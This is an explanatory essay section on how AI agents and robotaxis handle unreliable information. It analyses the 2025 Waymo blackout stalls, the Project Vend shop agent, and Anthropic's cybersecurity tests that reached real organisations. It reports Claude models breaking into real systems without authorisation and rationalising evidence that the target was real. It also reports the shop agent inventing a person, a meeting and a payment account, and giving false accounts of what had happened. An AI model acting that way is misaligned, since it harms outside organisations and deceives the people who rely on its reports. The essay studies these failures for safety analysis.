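An *ARC-AGI-3* game does not give the agent a false starting map or a tool that returns wrong values. An agent could become very good at learning rules from accurate observations and still follow an outdated note.

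## Incidents and reports from systems in use

Researchers who test agents choose which cues to falsify, but when a system fails in use, investigators have to work out afterwards what it predicted and what it could observe. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have published enough about some of their systems' failures for investigators to do this.

### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

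On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. A car can apply this rule by detecting that the signal is dark, without determining why the light is out.

As a check on this rule, the car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can cross, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

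Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline of the day. Signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. The total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

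A small rise in requests can cause long waits. Suppose remote staff can answer 600 requests an hour. At 500 requests an hour, cars wait only briefly. At 900, the backlog grows by 300 an hour, so a car that asks for help after one hour waits half an hour. Waymo had about 70 people on duty at any time to help its cars worldwide, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Its fleet had more than 2,500 cars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). That is enough staff if cars need help at different times, but in a blackout they all meet the same problem at once.

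The check therefore seems to have failed, rather than the rule. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the trouble began when the requests piled up. But remote workers may have confirmed many of these crossings, and the figure does not show how often they kept a car from crossing when it was dangerous. CBS News also reports that mobile service failed and the cars lost contact with the company, while Waymo, in its filing, blames only the number of requests. The difference matters because extra staff cannot help a car that has no mobile service.

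The cars' problem was mainly uncertainty about their current state, one of the three kinds of unreliability. A car at one dark traffic light had no way to detect whether the whole district had lost power. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars this information and reduces their requests. If the change prevents a similar jam in another large blackout, that will support the diagnosis.

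The company had also misjudged the dynamics, because its procedures relied on requests arriving in manageable numbers. During the outage, Waymo had the electricity company's estimates of when power would return, but these proved too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco's report on the city's March 2026 hearing. The number of waiting cars would probably have been a better guide. Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so its staff can respond without relying on a forecast.

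Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that these cars are generally programmed to stop when they are unsure. Stopping is sensible for one car on a quiet street, but a row of stopped cars can block a junction. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

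Removing the checks would create another risk. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where a driver who treats the dark light as a four-way stop may disobey an officer. Waymo later recalled its robotaxis because of trouble with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled junctions (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The four-way-stop rule is reliable only where nobody is directing traffic, so the car still needs to detect when someone is.

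One blackout is not enough to determine how many checks are worth making. Waymo would have to compare the delays the checks cause with the collisions they prevent, and it has disclosed only some information about the delays. At the hearing, its representatives declined to tell the city how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

### A shopkeeper with false beliefs

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office that a language-model agent ran for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was based on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set prices and used Slack to talk to customers, who were Anthropic employees. Staff at Andon Labs, an AI safety company, restocked the shelves. Claudius kept notes because the full history of the shop was too long for the model to process at once.

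For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account it had made up. On 31 March, it invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed out that there was no such person, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*.

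The next morning Claudius promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry goods, and Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Then it noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security staff explained that someone had modified it to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop normally.

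With Sarah and the payment account, Claudius was wrong about its current situation, including what had already happened. The promised delivery was also an error about dynamics, because Claudius expected an action to have an impossible result. The employees' accurate corrections did not help at first. Claudius's behaviour recovered after it combined a true observation, the date, with another invention. An agent that starts acting sensibly again may therefore still have a false account of what went wrong, and may rely on that account later if it saves it in its notes.

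Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. Claudius had been told that it was using email when it was using Slack, so it had some false information about its situation from the start. A single episode is not enough to tell whether this contributed.

Many of Claudius's business mistakes came instead from poor use of what it knew. An employee asked why it offered a discount to Anthropic staff when they made up about 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Controlled tests have found a similar gap between knowing and doing.

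### Records and procedures in the second phase

Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the shop newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop then rarely had a losing week. Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item, which made it less likely to sell below cost. It also had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. It then tended to quote higher prices and longer delivery times, but these were more realistic.

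The cost record kept information always in view that Claudius previously had to remember or look up. The required check took away its choice of whether to look. Both seem to have helped, and Anthropic counts the procedures among its most effective changes. But the models, tools and instructions also changed, and employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. The improvement cannot be credited to any one of these changes without a comparison that holds the others constant.

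A second agent was less useful as a check. Anthropic appointed a "CEO", based on the same underlying model, to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The CEO refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many as it refused. Anthropic attributes this to the two agents sharing many of the same blind spots, much like networks that agree on the same wrong prediction.

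People still had to correct some false beliefs. When an employee asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents misjudged the consequences and were ready to go ahead. The CEO cancelled the plan after a single message from another employee, who told them that an American law of 1958 bans such contracts.

In another case, during a vote on the CEO's name, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted the false claim and later announced that Mihir himself had been elected CEO. The people running the project had to overrule it. Many accurate corrections had also reached Claudius as messages from employees, so its readiness to accept a correction doesn't show that it could tell a true one from a false one.

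### Tests that reached real organisations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing exercises in which they had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Their instructions described the setting as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where to search, but a misconfiguration had left the internet available.

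When a model encounters a realistic company in such an exercise, there is some reason to think the company is simulated, since designers include realistic details on purpose. Suppose one exercise in 1,000 is connected to the internet by mistake, and each sign of a real target is ten times as likely in a connected exercise as in a sealed one. After one sign, the odds that the target is real are about 1 to 100. After three independent signs, they are about even. An agent should stop well before that point if it would lose little by stopping and a mistake would harm a real organisation.

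The three models responded differently to such signs:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but did not stop. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5** noted early in its run that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the systems gave the year as 2026. The date was correct, but the model took it as a sign that the setting was staged.
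- **An internal research model** treated the systems it reached as simulated for most of its run. It later concluded that its target was real and stopped.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty setup and the models' false belief that they were in a simulation. If so, the models were wrong about their current state. In September 2026, Anthropic withdrew part of this explanation because it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now judged that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly.

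The new assessment included experiments that restarted a model partway through its run with altered evidence. If Mythos 5 had acted as it did because it falsely believed something about the setting, clearer signs that the setting was real should have changed its actions. With clearer signs, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief so explains little of what it did, and its failure looks more like poor use of what it had observed.

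Anthropic also showed individual results from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to interpret the results as coming from a real system. This is weaker evidence of bias, because anyone told that an exercise is simulated has a reason to interpret the same result differently.

Opus 4.7 had correctly judged that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When it was restarted with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. The research model continued its attack in most restarts, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck. That decision was part of the reason Anthropic had cautiously suggested in July that newer models might respond better.

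The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the problem to how companies arrange such tests, since the same partner built every exercise involved. Sealing the exercises properly would have prevented the harm, but the models would still have treated evidence the same way, which could matter in other settings.

Anthropic then recreated the Mythos 5 exercise as an actual simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after stating that the setting was simulated, which this time was true, so these rates do not show how often the models would take such actions against a real target.

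### Stopping, asking and carrying on

| Case | What the system relied on | Cue it had | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars | The four-way-stop rule, with a remote check | A dark signal, usually recognised correctly | Often crossed, sometimes asked and waited |
| Claudius and "Sarah" | An invented conversation | A correction from Andon Labs | Carried on |
| The onion contract | A belief that the contract was acceptable | An employee's warning about the law | Stopped |
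| Opus 4.7 | An assumption that the target was in scope | Signs that the target was real | Accepted them and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | A statement that the setting was simulated | Signs that the internet was real | Explained them away and carried on |
| Research model | The same statement | Signs that the target was real | Carried on, then stopped |

No fixed ranking of which sources to trust would have worked in every case. In the misconfigured exercises, the models' observations were a better guide than their instructions. In the shop, messages from employees were sometimes the best evidence Claudius had and sometimes a trick. An agent has to judge a cue by how it was produced, as it does when a cue that was reliable in training stops being reliable.

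Stopping could also do more harm in the case of the cars, since a robotaxi that stops in a junction can delay an ambulance. The cars were still quick to stop, while most of the models continued with exercises they could have abandoned with almost no harm.

Asking for help works only if someone can answer in time. Waymo's cars could ask remote staff for help, but there were too few staff to handle a blackout. The models in the exercises worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours at a time with no person involved. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
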